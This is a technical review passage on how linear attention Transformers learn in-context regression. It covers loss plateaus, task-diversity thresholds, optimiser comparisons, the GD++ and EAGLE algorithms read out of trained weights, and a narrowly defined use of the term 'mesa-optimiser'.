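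The time to learn a direction scales with 1/λ², so the direction with variance 0.1 takes about 16 times as long as the one with variance 0.4. Multiplying three weights instead of two also makes the wait more sensitive to the starting size s. The length of the merged plateau is proportional to ln(1/s). With separate weights, the approximate equation that Zhang, Singh and colleagues derive for a growing head implies a wait proportional to 1/s. Reducing s from 0.01 to 0.0001 would therefore double the length of the merged plateau, but make the first plateau with separate weights 100 times as long.

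On long prompts, the version with separate matrices runs a recognisable algorithm at every plateau. After m drops in the loss, it performs principal component regression, which is least squares restricted to the m directions in which the inputs vary most. Someone who reverse-engineered the network after two drops would find regression on two components and could easily mistake it for the finished algorithm. After the last drop, the network approximates full least squares, as the merged version does. Merging the matrices therefore preserves the final algorithm but misrepresents how training reaches it, because in-context regression appears all at once in the merged version but improves one component at a time in the separate one.

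The staircase has fewer steps when the heads are larger. In practice a head has several key and query vectors that share a value weight, and once that weight has grown, the head's remaining vectors move away from zero quickly. With eight input variables, Zhang, Singh and colleagues saw eight clear plateaus for heads with one key-query pair, four for heads with two and two for heads with four. Larger starting weights shorten the plateaus in both versions, and at the largest size tested both losses decay smoothly from the start. Practical networks usually start with weights of intermediate size.

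Zhang, Singh and colleagues found the same contrast when they restored the softmax and kept the same data. The merged model again had one drop, while the separate model with a single key-query pair per head had several, with phases of slow progress between them. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) also finds stages in attention training from small weights, in a model that has trainable matrices outside attention. In the first stage, those matrices collapse onto a single direction, while the key and query weights stay near their small starting values because their gradient vanishes to first order at zero.

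### How many tasks and examples training needs

The convergence results assume an unlimited supply of new tasks. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, analyse a finite supply. They draw k task vectors once and build n training prompts from them, each with ℓ examples. They also simplify the layer until its prediction is linear in the remaining weights, so that ridge regression gives the trained weights directly. The theory therefore describes the minimiser but not how training reaches it. Its formulas give the test error in the limit where the number of input variables d becomes large and k, n and ℓ grow with it.

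The appropriate growth rates are one of the results. The prompt length ℓ and the number of tasks k must both grow in proportion to d. Each prompt has to determine a task vector with d components, and fewer tasks would not show how task vectors vary in all directions. The number of prompts n must grow in proportion to d² because the layer has about d² weights to learn.

More training prompts do not always help. Without regularisation, the error on new tasks grows without bound as n approaches d², the point where the number of prompts equals the number of weights. For long prompts and unlimited tasks, with t = n/d² and noise variance ρ, the error is

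1 − t + ρ/(1 − t) for t < 1, and ρt/(t − 1) for t > 1

For ρ = 0.01 this gives an error of 0.52 at t = 0.5 and 0.20 at t = 0.9, but 1.01 at t = 0.99, which is no better than always answering zero. By t = 2 the error has fallen to 0.02. This shape, known as double descent, arises because a model with just enough weights to fit every training answer also has to fit the noise in those answers. Regularisation flattens the peak in the error.

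The threshold for task diversity is k = d, where k is the number of training tasks and d is the dimension of the task vectors. Lu and colleagues measure generalisation by the difference between the error on new tasks and the error on the training tasks. When the prompts are long and numerous and the answers are free of noise, this gap is 1 − k/d below the threshold and zero above it. For example, 50 random task vectors in 100 dimensions span only 50 directions, so on average half of a new task vector's squared length lies in directions that training provided no information about. At finite prompt lengths the transition is smoother, and the gap shrinks in proportion to d/k when there are many tasks.

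Lu and colleagues compare the layer with an ideal memoriser, which stores all the training task vectors and averages them, weighted by how well each fits the prompt. For the memoriser to do well on new tasks, k would have to grow exponentially with d. They describe the layer below the threshold as memorising too, though it can do so only coarsely. Its weights can hold an average task vector and the directions the training tasks span, but not a list of tasks to choose from.

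Longer prompts can also increase the error. For some combinations of noise and task diversity, the error is lowest at a finite prompt length. Without regularisation, the error on new tasks diverges as prompts lengthen if k is smaller than both d and n/d. Lu and colleagues treat this divergence as peculiar to unregularised training.

Some steps in the derivation are heuristic, but simulations with around 100 input variables agree closely with the formulas. The theory does not cover softmax Transformers, but in those tested, including one with two attention blocks and feedforward layers, the number of prompts at which the error peaks also grew with d².

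Tasks outside such experiments rarely vary in every direction. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* extends the high-dimensional analysis to structured tasks and finds another sharp transition in the error, at a point that depends on the task structure. It also finds that chance fluctuations in a finite training set act as an implicit regulariser.

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) studies the training path for tasks in low-dimensional subspaces. It starts from small query and key matrices that already share the principal directions of the data. Those directions stay fixed, and training changes only the scale of each one. This fits the geometric account of the threshold. If all tasks lie in an r-dimensional subspace, r linearly independent task vectors span it, and r may be far smaller than d. However, nothing in training pushes the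 layer to handle tasks outside the subspace.

*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) simplifies the layer further by fixing the value matrix to the identity and training only the merged key-query matrix, with weight decay. The model's behavior depends on the input dimension D, the prompt length N and the task diversity P. Each training prompt has its own task vector, so P is the number of both prompts and tasks. Lu and colleagues vary these two numbers separately, so their threshold k = d isn't directly comparable with a threshold in P. Fixing the value matrix also removes the product of trainable weights that caused the plateaus. The prediction becomes linear in the weights and the loss becomes convex, so this model is better suited to questions about data than about sudden drops in the loss.

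### Whether linear models train like full Transformers

Language models are hard to train with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch and applies one step size to all weights. Practitioners mostly use Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight to the recent size of its gradients. *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)* (Ahn, Yun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Adam's advantage also appears in a three-layer linear Transformer trained on regression with five input variables. The researchers chose the best of ten learning rates for each optimiser and setting, and repeated the runs with six random seeds.

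Ahn, Yun and colleagues found that Adam reduced the loss faster than SGD in all three data settings they tried, as it does in full Transformers. The gradient noise was also heavy-tailed, meaning that batches occasionally give a gradient very far from the average, which earlier work had found for full Transformers too. They then compared the curvature of the loss along each optimizer's path by dividing the largest curvature by the median one. After 750 steps, this ratio was 1.8 to 9.6 times as high for SGD as for Adam, compared with published figures of 1.7 to 3.5 for layers of a full Transformer at the same step.

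These experiments show that the gap between Adam and SGD can arise without softmax, feedforward layers or language data, but it may have a different cause in a language model. Ahn, Yun and colleagues warn that regression may not capture the features of language and that their findings lack a theoretical foundation.

The small model is more useful for testing explanations, because an experimenter can change one property of the data at a time. One popular explanation for Adam's advantage over SGD is that SGD performs badly when gradient noise is heavy-tailed. Ahn, Yun and colleagues compared inputs of constant length with inputs whose lengths had a heavy-tailed distribution. The heavy-tailed inputs gave heavier-tailed gradient noise and slowed both optimisers, but Adam's relative advantage was about the same with both kinds of input. That agrees with earlier experiments on full Transformers,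 in which Adam kept its advantage even when every step used the whole dataset, which removes sampling noise from the gradient. The gap between the optimisers did widen as the number of layers rose from two to eight.

Ahn, Yun and colleagues merged the key and query matrices, and report that the loss curve with separate matrices was "largely similar". This seems to contradict Zhang, Singh and colleagues, who found a single drop in loss with merged matrices and a staircase of drops with separate ones. Different set-ups probably explain the disagreement. The staircase is clearest with many small heads, unequal input variances and tiny starting weights, whereas Ahn, Yun and colleagues compared the curves using inputs with equal variances. This one comparison therefore doesn't establish that merging is harmless in general.

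The staircase also depends on the optimiser. Muon, a recent alternative to Adam, evens out the singular values of each weight update, so that no direction in a matrix moves much faster than the others. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) applies an idealised, continuous version of this rule to linear attention with separate keys and queries, and finds that all heads learn at the same time, whereas under gradient descent the model learns one component at a time. The derivation groups the key vectors of all the heads into one matrix and the query vectors into another, which changes the dynamics under Muon but not under gradient flow. In simulations without this regrouping, the heads still learned together.

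Some convergence theory now also covers softmax attention. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) compares softmax training on finite prompts with linear attention on infinitely long ones, where the convergence argument of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett carries over. In Gaussian regression with weights w, suppose an example with input x and answer y gets the score xᵀu, where u depends on the new input. As the prompt grows, the softmax average of the answers tends to wᵀSu, where S is the covariance of the inputs. Linear attention averages y(xᵀu), which tends to the same value. This agreement relies on Gaussian inputs and long prompts.

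*Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) makes softmax attention converge quickly to a global minimum by preconditioning the training steps. It also merges the key and query matrices, but acknowledges that training can follow a very different path when they are separate.

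## Experiments that match trained linear models to gradient descent

The convergence proofs assume that training starts from specially chosen weights. Von Oswald and colleagues instead started from small random weights, trained with Adam, and checked in several ways whether the resulting model performed gradient descent.

### A single layer

Each prompt contained ten examples, each with ten input variables. The inputs came from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1, and the answers followed a random linear rule without noise. Every training step used 2,048 new prompts. Von Oswald and colleagues chose the construction's one free number, the step size, to minimise the loss on 10,000 prompts. They trained the layer with five random seeds and compared it with the construction on 10,000 validation prompts.

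The trained layer and the gradient step had the same high loss. For Gaussian inputs, the formula of Ahn and colleagues puts the lowest possible error of such a layer at 11/21, or 52%, of the variance of y. Agreement is more informative when the loss is this high. The later theorem of Mahankali and colleagues makes the result less surprising, though, because its symmetry argument also works for these uniform inputs: swapping two variables or flipping the sign of one doesn't change their distribution. The best possible layer must therefore take a gradient step. The experiment also shows that ordinary training finds this layer, although with some seeds the loss stayed flat for a while first.

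The next comparison used the sensitivity of the prediction to the new input. For a linear layer, this is the weight vector that the layer computes from the prompt. If it matches the vector from the gradient step, the predictions match for every new input that could follow that prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. They also measured the distance between the vectors, because cosine similarity ignores length. For example, (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a cosine similarity of 1, but the second gives predictions twice as large. Both measures showed almost perfect agreement.

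These comparisons only concern outputs. To compare the weights, von Oswald and colleagues divided the trained key-query product by the mean of its diagonal, multiplied the value-projection product by the same number, and averaged the rescaled weights with those of the construction. Averaging two sets of weights can easily produce a network that performs badly even when both sets compute the same function, as in the two-weight example from the previous section. Here the averaged layer had the same loss as the trained layer and the construction, so the trained weights matched the construction up to a single scale factor.

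The layer also matched gradient descent on prompts unlike those in its training. Von Oswald and colleagues widened and narrowed the input range and drew inputs from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions, and the two losses still matched. They also rescaled w, but this test is weaker than it looks. Any layer whose prediction is proportional to the answers in the prompt will pass it, because doubling w doubles both the prediction and the correct answer.

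Finally, von Oswald and colleagues applied the trained layer repeatedly to its own output. Both the layer and the gradient step diverged quickly, since training had tuned them for a single step. When they multiplied every update by 0.75, both reduced the loss steadily over 50 applications. With other factors, the two differed somewhat, and gradient descent was slightly more robust.

Applying a trained layer repeatedly tests weights that don't affect the loss in one-layer training. That loss depends only on the query's last entry after one pass, so changes the layer makes to the inputs don't affect it. The layer's response to the last entry of the token it is updating doesn't affect it either, because that entry is zero for the query. On a second pass, both would affect the prediction. The weights that control them get no gradient in training and so stay close to their tiny starting values,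 which probably explains why the repeated layer still behaves like gradient descent.

### Deeper models and GD++

Plain gradient descent no longer matches the trained model when there is more than one layer. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a looped model, which applies the same layer twice, and it outperformed two steps of gradient descent with a tuned step size. Its inferred weight vectors resembled those of gradient descent early in training but diverged from them as training continued.

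The algorithm that restored the match was GD++, which updates each token (xⱼ, yⱼ) as follows:

xⱼ ← (I − γXXᵀ) xⱼ

yⱼ ← yⱼ − Δwᵀxⱼ

X holds the current example inputs as columns, Δw is the usual gradient step, and γ is one additional number. The first line shrinks the inputs most in the directions where the examples vary most, and the second line is the original construction. One head can do both if the part of the product of its value and projection matrices that acts on the inputs is −γ times the identity instead of zero. The trained weights of a looped three-layer model had this pattern.

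The first line changes the inputs, which affects the prediction only if a later layer uses them. This is why GD++ appears with two layers but not with one.

The benefit is the lower condition number described earlier, since each eigenvalue λ of XXᵀ becomes λ(1 − γλ)². For prompts with 25 examples, von Oswald and colleagues found eigenvalues between 0.097 and 7.7 across 10,000 tasks, and a trained looped model had γ = 0.099. With this γ, an eigenvalue of 7.7 becomes about 0.43, while one of 0.097 hardly changes. The largest possible result is 1.5, for eigenvalues near 3.4. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest therefore falls from about 80 to 16. A γ of 0.13 would be too large, because it would reduce the eigenvalue of 7.7 to almost zero and nearly erase that direction from the data.

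GD++ with a tuned γ and step size matched the looped two-layer model in loss and inferred weight vectors, and, as before, averaging the weights did no harm. A looped ten-layer model gave similar results, but it had a higher loss than a five-layer model with separate weights in each layer, so choosing a different step size and γ at each step evidently helps.

To match that five-layer model, von Oswald and colleagues had to tune ten numbers, a step size and a γ for each layer. The predictions and sensitivities then agreed almost perfectly, but the weight comparison failed for most seeds, as averaging the trained weights with the constructed ones increased the loss. Von Oswald and colleagues attribute this to scale factors that interact across layers, and leave a better correction to future work. The evidence for this model is therefore behavioural, though the failed comparison doesn't show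 that the model runs a different algorithm.

### Was GD++ fitted after the fact?

The researchers introduced GD++ after gradient descent had failed to fit, and it has more adjustable parameters. If researchers can keep modifying an algorithm, some version will eventually match almost any network, so a good fit on the training distribution is weaker evidence for GD++ than it was for the single gradient step.

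Several facts count against this objection. Ten numbers are few compared with the 1,210 entries in the merged matrices of the five-layer model, and the same ten are used for every prompt. For looped models, von Oswald and colleagues could also read γ directly from the trained weights. It fell from 0.179 for prompts with 10 examples to 0.029 for prompts with 100, and was always close to the value that would most improve the condition number. This agreement would be surprising if γ were an arbitrary fitting parameter.

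The tests on unfamiliar inputs are more important, because γ and the step sizes were already fixed. The looped two-layer model and GD++ behaved almost identically on them, even with new families of input distributions. The five-layer model matched well near the training range but less well far from it. The results far from the training range are also less informative than they seem, because in experiments with more than two layers, von Oswald and colleagues clipped every token entry to between −10 and 10 after each step, both in the model and in the algorithm. This limits how large either loss can get and partly explains why the two curves level off.

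In *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) compared linear Transformers with unrestricted weights to trained models that could only run GD++, with separate weights in each layer. On noise-free prompts with ten Gaussian inputs and 20 examples, the two-layer GD++ model had an error of 0.341, against 0.264 for the unrestricted one. With three layers, the errors were 0.019 and 0.012. From four layers on, both errors were close to zero and GD++ was no longer clearly worse.

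GD++ is a well-supported account of the looped two-layer model. It is also a good approximation for models with separate weights, though the shallow ones can do somewhat better by departing from it.

### Regression with unknown noise

Vladymyrov and colleagues then looked for a task where the departure would matter. Each of their prompts has its own noise level σ, which the model isn't given. The ideal ridge penalty, σ², therefore changes from prompt to prompt, and a good model has to estimate from the prompt how much weight to give the answers.

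The trained models had one to seven layers, with one head per layer. One version had unrestricted matrices, another had diagonal matrices, and a third could only run GD++. The baselines were forms of ridge regression that differed in how they estimated the noise variance σ². The simplest used one tuned value for all prompts. An adaptive version estimated σ² from each prompt's least-squares residuals, and a tuned version also capped and rescaled this estimate. The table shows how much each error exceeds that of ridge regression with the true σ.

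| Method | σ uniform up to 3 | σ uniform up to 5 | σ either 1 or 3 | σ either 1, 3 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge, one noise value for all prompts | 0.161 | 0.365 | 0.222 | 0.422 |
| Ridge, adaptive | 0.034 | 0.068 | 0.051 | 0.084 |
| Ridge, adaptive and tuned | 0.023 | 0.049 | 0.021 | 0.054 |
| GD++, 7 layers | 0.161 | 0.344 | 0.222 | 0.422 |
| Diagonal matrices, 7 layers | 0.027 | 0.047 | 0.018 | 0.046 |
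| Unrestricted matrices, 7 layers | 0.025 | 0.047 | 0.010 | 0.035 |

GD++ performs about as well as ridge regression with one noise value for all prompts, and adding layers beyond four hardly improves it. The less constrained models clearly outperform the adaptive baseline. They outperform the tuned baseline by a wide margin only when σ takes a few fixed values, and they do slightly worse than it for σ up to 3. The baselines have the advantage of inverting a matrix exactly, which these models can't do. Vladymyrov and colleagues report that an adaptive ridge estimator based on gradient descent needs about 100 iterations to converge.

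To explain the result, they analyse the diagonal models. Because all input variables are interchangeable, each layer reduces to four numbers, which control how inputs change inputs, how answers change inputs, how inputs change answers, and how answers change answers.

 In symbols, with all sums over the examples, the layer computes

xⱼ ← xⱼ + a Σ xᵢ(xᵢᵀxⱼ) + b yⱼ Σ yᵢxᵢ

yⱼ ← yⱼ + c Σ yᵢ(xᵢᵀxⱼ) + f yⱼ Σ yᵢ²

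GD++ uses only a and c. The f term multiplies every answer and the current prediction by 1 + f Σ yᵢ². Noisier prompts have larger answers, so a negative f shrinks their predictions more. Ridge regression has roughly the same effect when the inputs are standard Gaussian, because it multiplies the least-squares solution by about n/(n + σ²), where n is the number of examples and σ is the noise standard deviation. With 20 examples, this factor is 0.95 at σ = 1 and 0.44 at σ = 5.

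The number b adjusts the step size. Suppose one layer uses only b and the next uses only c, and that the c layer would normally take a plain gradient step. Vladymyrov and colleagues show that the step size is then approximately −c(1 + b Σ rᵢ²), where rᵢ are the errors that remain after a least-squares fit. When b is negative, the step shrinks as the noise increases, which resembles stopping gradient descent early to avoid fitting noise.

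Their approximation drops a term that isn't always small. Multiplying out the two layers exactly gives a step size of −c(1 + b Σ yᵢ²), which depends on the sum of the squared answers. A two-layer model therefore can't distinguish noisy answers from answers that are large because w is large. For ten inputs and 20 examples, Σ yᵢ² averages 320 both for noise-free prompts with ‖w‖² = 16 and for prompts with ‖w‖² = 10 and σ² = 6. With b = −0.001, the step is multiplied by 0.68 in both cases. In a deeper model, earlier layers can first subtract most of the part that a linear rule explains, so the sum reflects the noise more closely. This fits the finding that two-layer models did well only at a middling noise level, while those with three or more layers improved across the whole range.

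The explanation relies on diagonal weights. Vladymyrov and colleagues found that the unrestricted matrices were mostly diagonal, possibly with a low-rank part, and that the diagonal and unrestricted models had similar errors when the noise was uniformly distributed. But when the noise level σ was either 1 or 3, the diagonal model's excess error was 0.018 and the unrestricted model's only 0.010. The diagonal model did better on noise levels absent from training. The two models' intermediate predictions also developed differently. The unrestricted model improved first on prompts with little noise, and its last layers made the predictions for noisy prompts worse. Vladymyrov and colleagues believe the two models implement different algorithms. Even for the diagonal model, they explain what each number does only in simplified cases and do not trace a trained seven-layer network step by step.

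They also prove that in every linear Transformer that masks the query, whatever its weights, the query's last entry after each layer is −wᵀx for some vector w that depends on the prompt. Because the architecture guarantees that the model maintains a linear predictor, finding one is not evidence of gradient descent. Only the way w changes from layer to layer can provide that evidence.

### Predicting a sequence

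Regression prompts give the examples as input-output pairs. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) uses a task closer to language modelling, in which the model predicts the next item at every position in a sequence. Each item is a vector s, and the next is Ws plus noise, where W is a new random orthogonal matrix for each sequence. In two dimensions, the items could be positions of a point that moves around a circle by the same unknown angle at every step. The model has to infer W from the items so far.

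Each pair of neighbouring items is a regression example, with the earlier item as the input and the later one as the target. For the linear models, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues put both items into the same token. One trained layer then closely matched one gradient step on these pairs, in both its weights and its loss. To fit the layer's outputs perfectly, they had to adjust both the starting guess for W and the step size.

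In deeper models, stacking gradient steps no longer gives ordinary gradient descent, because each token can only use earlier ones. In the second layer, the errors carried by early tokens are based on less data than those carried by later tokens, so adding them up mixes errors from different estimates of W. The paper therefore proposes another algorithm, in which most layers correct the scales of the inputs and a single gradient step follows. With enough layers, this algorithm approaches regularised least squares.

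The weight matrices of the trained six-layer model consisted of blocks, each close to a multiple of the identity. Replacing every block with its average multiple of the identity reduced the parameters per head from 3,200 to 16. With four heads in each layer, the total fell from 76,800 to 384. The compressed model had nearly the same loss as the original, and so did a model whose weights were the average of the compressed and trained weights.

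But the researchers could not say what algorithm the 384 numbers implement. They call the formula "convoluted" and found it hard to connect to their proposed algorithm. This is almost the reverse of the five-layer regression model, where the algorithm had a clear interpretation but the weights didn't match.

A short description of a model is enough to reproduce its outputs, but someone who understands the algorithm can also predict them without doing the whole calculation. For example, anyone who knows that a layer takes a gradient step from zero can tell that tripling the inputs makes the step nine times too large, and that repeating the step may then diverge. Someone who has only the 384 numbers can compute the right output for any sequence, but has to run the model to learn where it fails.

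The paper lacks an interpretation, so it relies on indirect evidence. Linear probes, which are linear regressions from a model's internal state to some quantity of interest, recovered the next item better after each layer. This is weak evidence, since any model that improves its prediction gradually would produce the same result. The probes also recovered the rescaled inputs that the proposed algorithm would compute. This result is more specific, but a probe can recover a quantity that the model never uses. The proposed algorithm, tuned for its own best performance rather than to imitate the model, also reached nearly the same loss with the same number of steps. This behavioural match is fairly weak because it compares losses rather than individual predictions.

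### What "mesa-optimiser" means here

Both papers by von Oswald and colleagues describe their trained models as mesa-optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019 for a trained model that itself runs an optimisation process, with an internal objective that may differ from the one it was trained on. In the sequence task, the proposed internal objective at position t is

L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ‖²

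where the sum runs over the neighbouring pairs seen so far and Φ is the current guess for W. Φ exists only in the model's activations and vanishes when the sequence ends. The objective is a squared error on the prompt, so the term here implies nothing about goals in the outside world or plans to achieve them.

It is also a weak kind of optimisation. The layers never calculate L or compare alternative values of Φ, and they stop after a fixed number of updates, whether or not the error is small. Researchers infer the objective from the form of the updates, and one update may not be enough to identify it. In regression from w = 0, the first gradient step for squared error is the same as the one for maximising Σ yᵢwᵀxᵢ, which has no maximum. The two objectives give different updates only from the second step, because the steps for squared error get smaller as the errors shrink, while those for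 the other objective stay the same. The experiment with the repeated layer is therefore better evidence for a squared-error objective than any test of a single pass.

The internal objective can differ from the training objective even in these small models. Training rewards accurate predictions for new inputs, while the internal objective rewards a close fit to the examples in the prompt. When the examples are noisy, the closest fit also fits some of the noise, which makes predictions less accurate. The models of Vladymyrov and colleagues handle this by taking smaller steps on noisy prompts, so they stop before reaching the minimum of the internal objective.

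## Reading an explicit algorithm out of the weights

The compressed sequence model's 384 numbers reproduced its outputs but did not explain them. Lutz and colleagues got further with the networks they trained on matrix completion. They reduced every layer to the same four lines of algebra, which they named EAGLE (Emergent Algorithm for Global Low-rank Estimation). The rule is short enough that one can prove how fast it converges and then check which of its properties the trained network has.

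### Filling in a missing corner

Each prompt is a 20-by-20 matrix with four blocks:

X = [ A  C ; B  D ]

A has 18 rows and 18 columns, and D is the 2-by-2 block in the lower right corner. The network receives zeros in place of D and has to predict D. This is possible because A and the whole matrix both have rank 10. The bottom two rows are therefore linear combinations of the top 18, so some matrix W satisfies both B = WA and D = WC.

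The task is in-context linear regression with two answers per example. The columns of A are example inputs, the columns of B are the corresponding answers, and the columns of C are new inputs. The standard estimate of D fits W by least squares, and numerical analysts call this estimate the Nyström approximation.

To make the task hard for gradient descent, Lutz and colleagues build X from two random matrices whose ten columns each have 0.7 times the variance of the one before. X then has a condition number on the order of 1,000. Half of the training matrices also contain some noise.

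Each token is a row of X, so it holds the values of one variable across all examples. In the regression experiments, each token held one example instead, a difference that matters when comparing EAGLE with GD++. A fixed mask excludes the bottom two rows from every weighted sum.

Lutz and colleagues trained four-layer networks under three regimes. In the first, attention is unrestricted. In the second, queries and keys have only five components, which reduces the computation per layer. The third simulates data split across several machines. Each machine has its own columns of A and B and its own attention head, which computes scores from that machine's data alone but can send its output to all the other machines.

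### From weights to four lines

Lutz and colleagues start by reducing the number of heads per layer from eight to one, which has little effect on the test error in the unrestricted regime. Each layer then has two matrices of 400 entries, one merging key and query and the other merging value and projection. They set to zero every entry smaller in magnitude than 1.5 times the matrix's mean absolute entry. (In a diagonal matrix with 18 equal entries, this threshold is about 7% of a diagonal entry.) They then cluster the entries into two values in the first matrix and three in the second, and check that the predictions hardly change.

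The remaining entries are on the diagonal. The key-query matrix has α₁ in its first 18 diagonal positions and zeros elsewhere. The value-projection matrix has α₂ in its first 18 diagonal positions and α₃ in the last two. Averages over ten training runs show the same pattern, and training on noisy data doesn't change it.

The scores of the top rows with each other are α₁AAᵀ, and those of the bottom rows with the top rows are α₁BAᵀ. The layer multiplies these scores by the values of the top rows, α₂A and α₃C, and adds the result to the old tokens. A therefore changes by α₁α₂AAᵀA, B by α₁α₂BAᵀA, C by α₁α₃AAᵀC, and D by α₁α₃BAᵀC. Only the products α₁α₂ and α₁α₃ appear, so these two numbers replace the original 800.

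The last step is to explain how these two numbers vary from layer to layer. Lutz and colleagues found that both are inversely proportional to ‖A‖², where ‖A‖ is the largest singular value of A at that layer. (The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions.) With ρ = 1/‖A‖², the layer computes

A ← A − ηρ AAᵀA

B ← B − ηρ BAᵀA

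C ← C − γρ AAᵀC

D ← D + γρ BAᵀC

with η ≈ 1 and γ ≈ 1.9 in the trained networks. The plus sign in the last line follows the convergence proof. In the weights, C and D share a coefficient, so the block D actually accumulates the negative of the answer, as the query's last entry did in the regression construction.

The other regimes produce variants of the same algorithm. When the data is split across machines, each machine applies the rule to its own columns and sends the others only its changes to C and D, which they average. These changes amount to 40 numbers per layer, although the architecture allows the machines to share everything. With low-rank attention, the network replaces A and B in the products with AS and BS, where S is a matrix that mixes the 18 example columns into five. Numerical analysts call this compression a sketch.

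In the unrestricted regime, the rule's state stays close to the network's. The squared difference per entry peaks at 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ after the second layer and falls to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ after the fourth. These differences are small compared with the mean square of the prompt's entries, which is about 0.1 given the recipe for the data, though they are a larger share of the later states, in which A and C have shrunk. But fixing the ratio of γ to η at 1.92 in every layer, as Lutz and colleagues do, adds a squared prediction error of 3.5 × 10⁻⁴, about a third of the error that the trained network makes anyway.

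The low-rank networks have the smallest state differences, at most 0.14 × 10⁻⁴, but the least satisfying description. EAGLE requires the same sketch in both merged matrices, but the two trained blocks have a relative difference of 0.28 after rescaling. The blocks' eigenvalues and entries are distributed like those of a random sketch. However, a newly drawn sketch would lead to different states, so reproducing a particular network requires copying the sketch S from its weights.

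### How the rule reaches the answer

The first two lines multiply A and B on the right by the same matrix, I − ηρAᵀA, so if B = WA held before, it still holds afterwards. The examples still satisfy the original rule W, while their scales become more equal.

The last two lines use up the new inputs. The fourth line applies W to whatever the third removes from C and adds the result to D, so the sum D + WC never changes. At the start, D is zero and the sum is the correct answer, so once C has shrunk to zero, D is the correct answer.

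C shrinks quickly only in directions where A has large singular values, so the conditioning matters. With η = 1/3, the first line turns each singular value s into s(1 − s²/3). If the largest singular value is 1, it becomes 0.67, while a singular value of 0.1 hardly changes. After rescaling so that the largest value is 1 again, the small one is 0.15. The table follows this pair through nine steps with γ = 1 and gives the share of the answer still missing in the weak direction. The last column is for plain gradient descent on the unchanged data, with step size 1/‖A‖².

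| Step | Condition number afterwards | Missing with EAGLE | Missing with gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 97% | 98% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 92% | 97% |
| 4 | 2.1 | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 64% | 95% |
| 6 | 1.2 | 36% | 94% |
| 7 | 1.04 | 10% | 93% |
| 8 | 1.002 | 0.7% | 92% |
| 9 | 1.000 | 0.002% | 91% |

Gradient descent needs almost 500 steps to get down to 0.7%.

Convergence is slow at first because a singular value far below the largest one grows by a factor of only about 1.5 per step relative to it, so the number of early steps depends on the logarithm of the condition number. Convergence is fast near the end because the curve s(1 − s²/3) is flat at s = 1, so values slightly below 1 map to almost the same value as 1. A relative gap of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.015, and a gap of 0.01 to 0.00015. The curve is flat at s = 1 only when the constant is 1/3.

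Lutz and colleagues prove that with η = 1/3 and γ = 1, the number of steps needed to reach an error ε grows like log κ + log log(1/ε), where κ is the condition number of A. Because of the double logarithm, going from six correct digits to twelve takes about one more step. Second-order methods such as Newton's converge at the same rate, and Vladymyrov and colleagues had already proved it for GD++, with the same constant of 1/3. Their proof first conditions the inputs over many layers and then takes a single gradient step. EAGLE predicts while it conditions, which reduces the error. In the example above, seven conditioning steps and one gradient step leave 6.7% of the answer missing, ten times as much as eight steps of EAGLE.

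However, the theorem describes long runs, and the trained networks have only four layers. With the theorem's constants, each step reduces the condition number by a factor of at most 1.5, so four steps can lower it from 1,000 to only about 200. The network stops long before the fast phase would begin in the weakest directions.

### What the speed comparisons measure

The benchmarks therefore run EAGLE as a standalone numerical method, for as many steps as it needs. They mainly compare it with the conjugate gradient method, a standard improvement on gradient descent that chooses its search directions so that later steps don't undo earlier ones. On 240 × 240 matrices with a condition number of 10,000, Lutz and colleagues report that EAGLE needs about 100 times fewer iterations than conjugate gradient.

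But each iteration of EAGLE requires far more computation, because it multiplies whole matrices. That takes on the order of 240³ operations, while conjugate gradient multiplies a matrix by a vector or two, which takes on the order of 240². In operation counts, this 240-fold difference more than cancels the saving in iterations, though modern hardware is relatively efficient at large matrix products. A direct solver also needs only about as many operations as a single matrix product, whatever the condition number. Lutz and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe EAGLE as matching direct solvers up to a logarithmic factor, which makes it slower on a single machine.

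Sketching shortens each iteration, as intended, from 21 milliseconds with all 240 columns to 5 milliseconds with a sketch of 30. But the number of iterations grows in proportion to the compression, eightfold in this case, so the total time would roughly double. EAGLE compares better with other sketched methods. At a condition number of 10,000, it takes about a third as long as sketched conjugate gradient.

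The strongest case for using EAGLE in practice is when data is spread across machines and sharing it is impractical. Direct solvers and conjugate gradient would need to pool the data, so the main alternative is gradient descent, which sends the same amount per round but needs 10 to 100 times as many rounds. The theorem for this setting replaces the condition number of the pooled data with 1/α, where α measures how well the machines' inputs cover every direction. For each unit vector, consider the squared length of its projection onto the span of each machine's inputs, averaged over machines; α is the smallest such average. If every machine's inputs span all directions, α is 1. (Lutz and colleagues say that α is also 1 when the machines' data lie in orthogonal subspaces, but by their formula two such machines have α = 1/2.) With α near 1, EAGLE reached an error of 0.01 within 15 rounds with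 either one machine or eight.

These results are about the EAGLE rule itself, so they would hold even if no Transformer ran it. The important question for interpretability is whether the rule predicts the network's behavior.

### Where the network and the rule part ways

The formula for EAGLE divides by ‖A‖², which a linear attention layer cannot do. Lutz and colleagues found that the scale of the trained layers tracks the largest ‖A‖ in a batch of 1,024 training matrices. The network uses one scale for all prompts instead of computing a new one for each, as EAGLE does.

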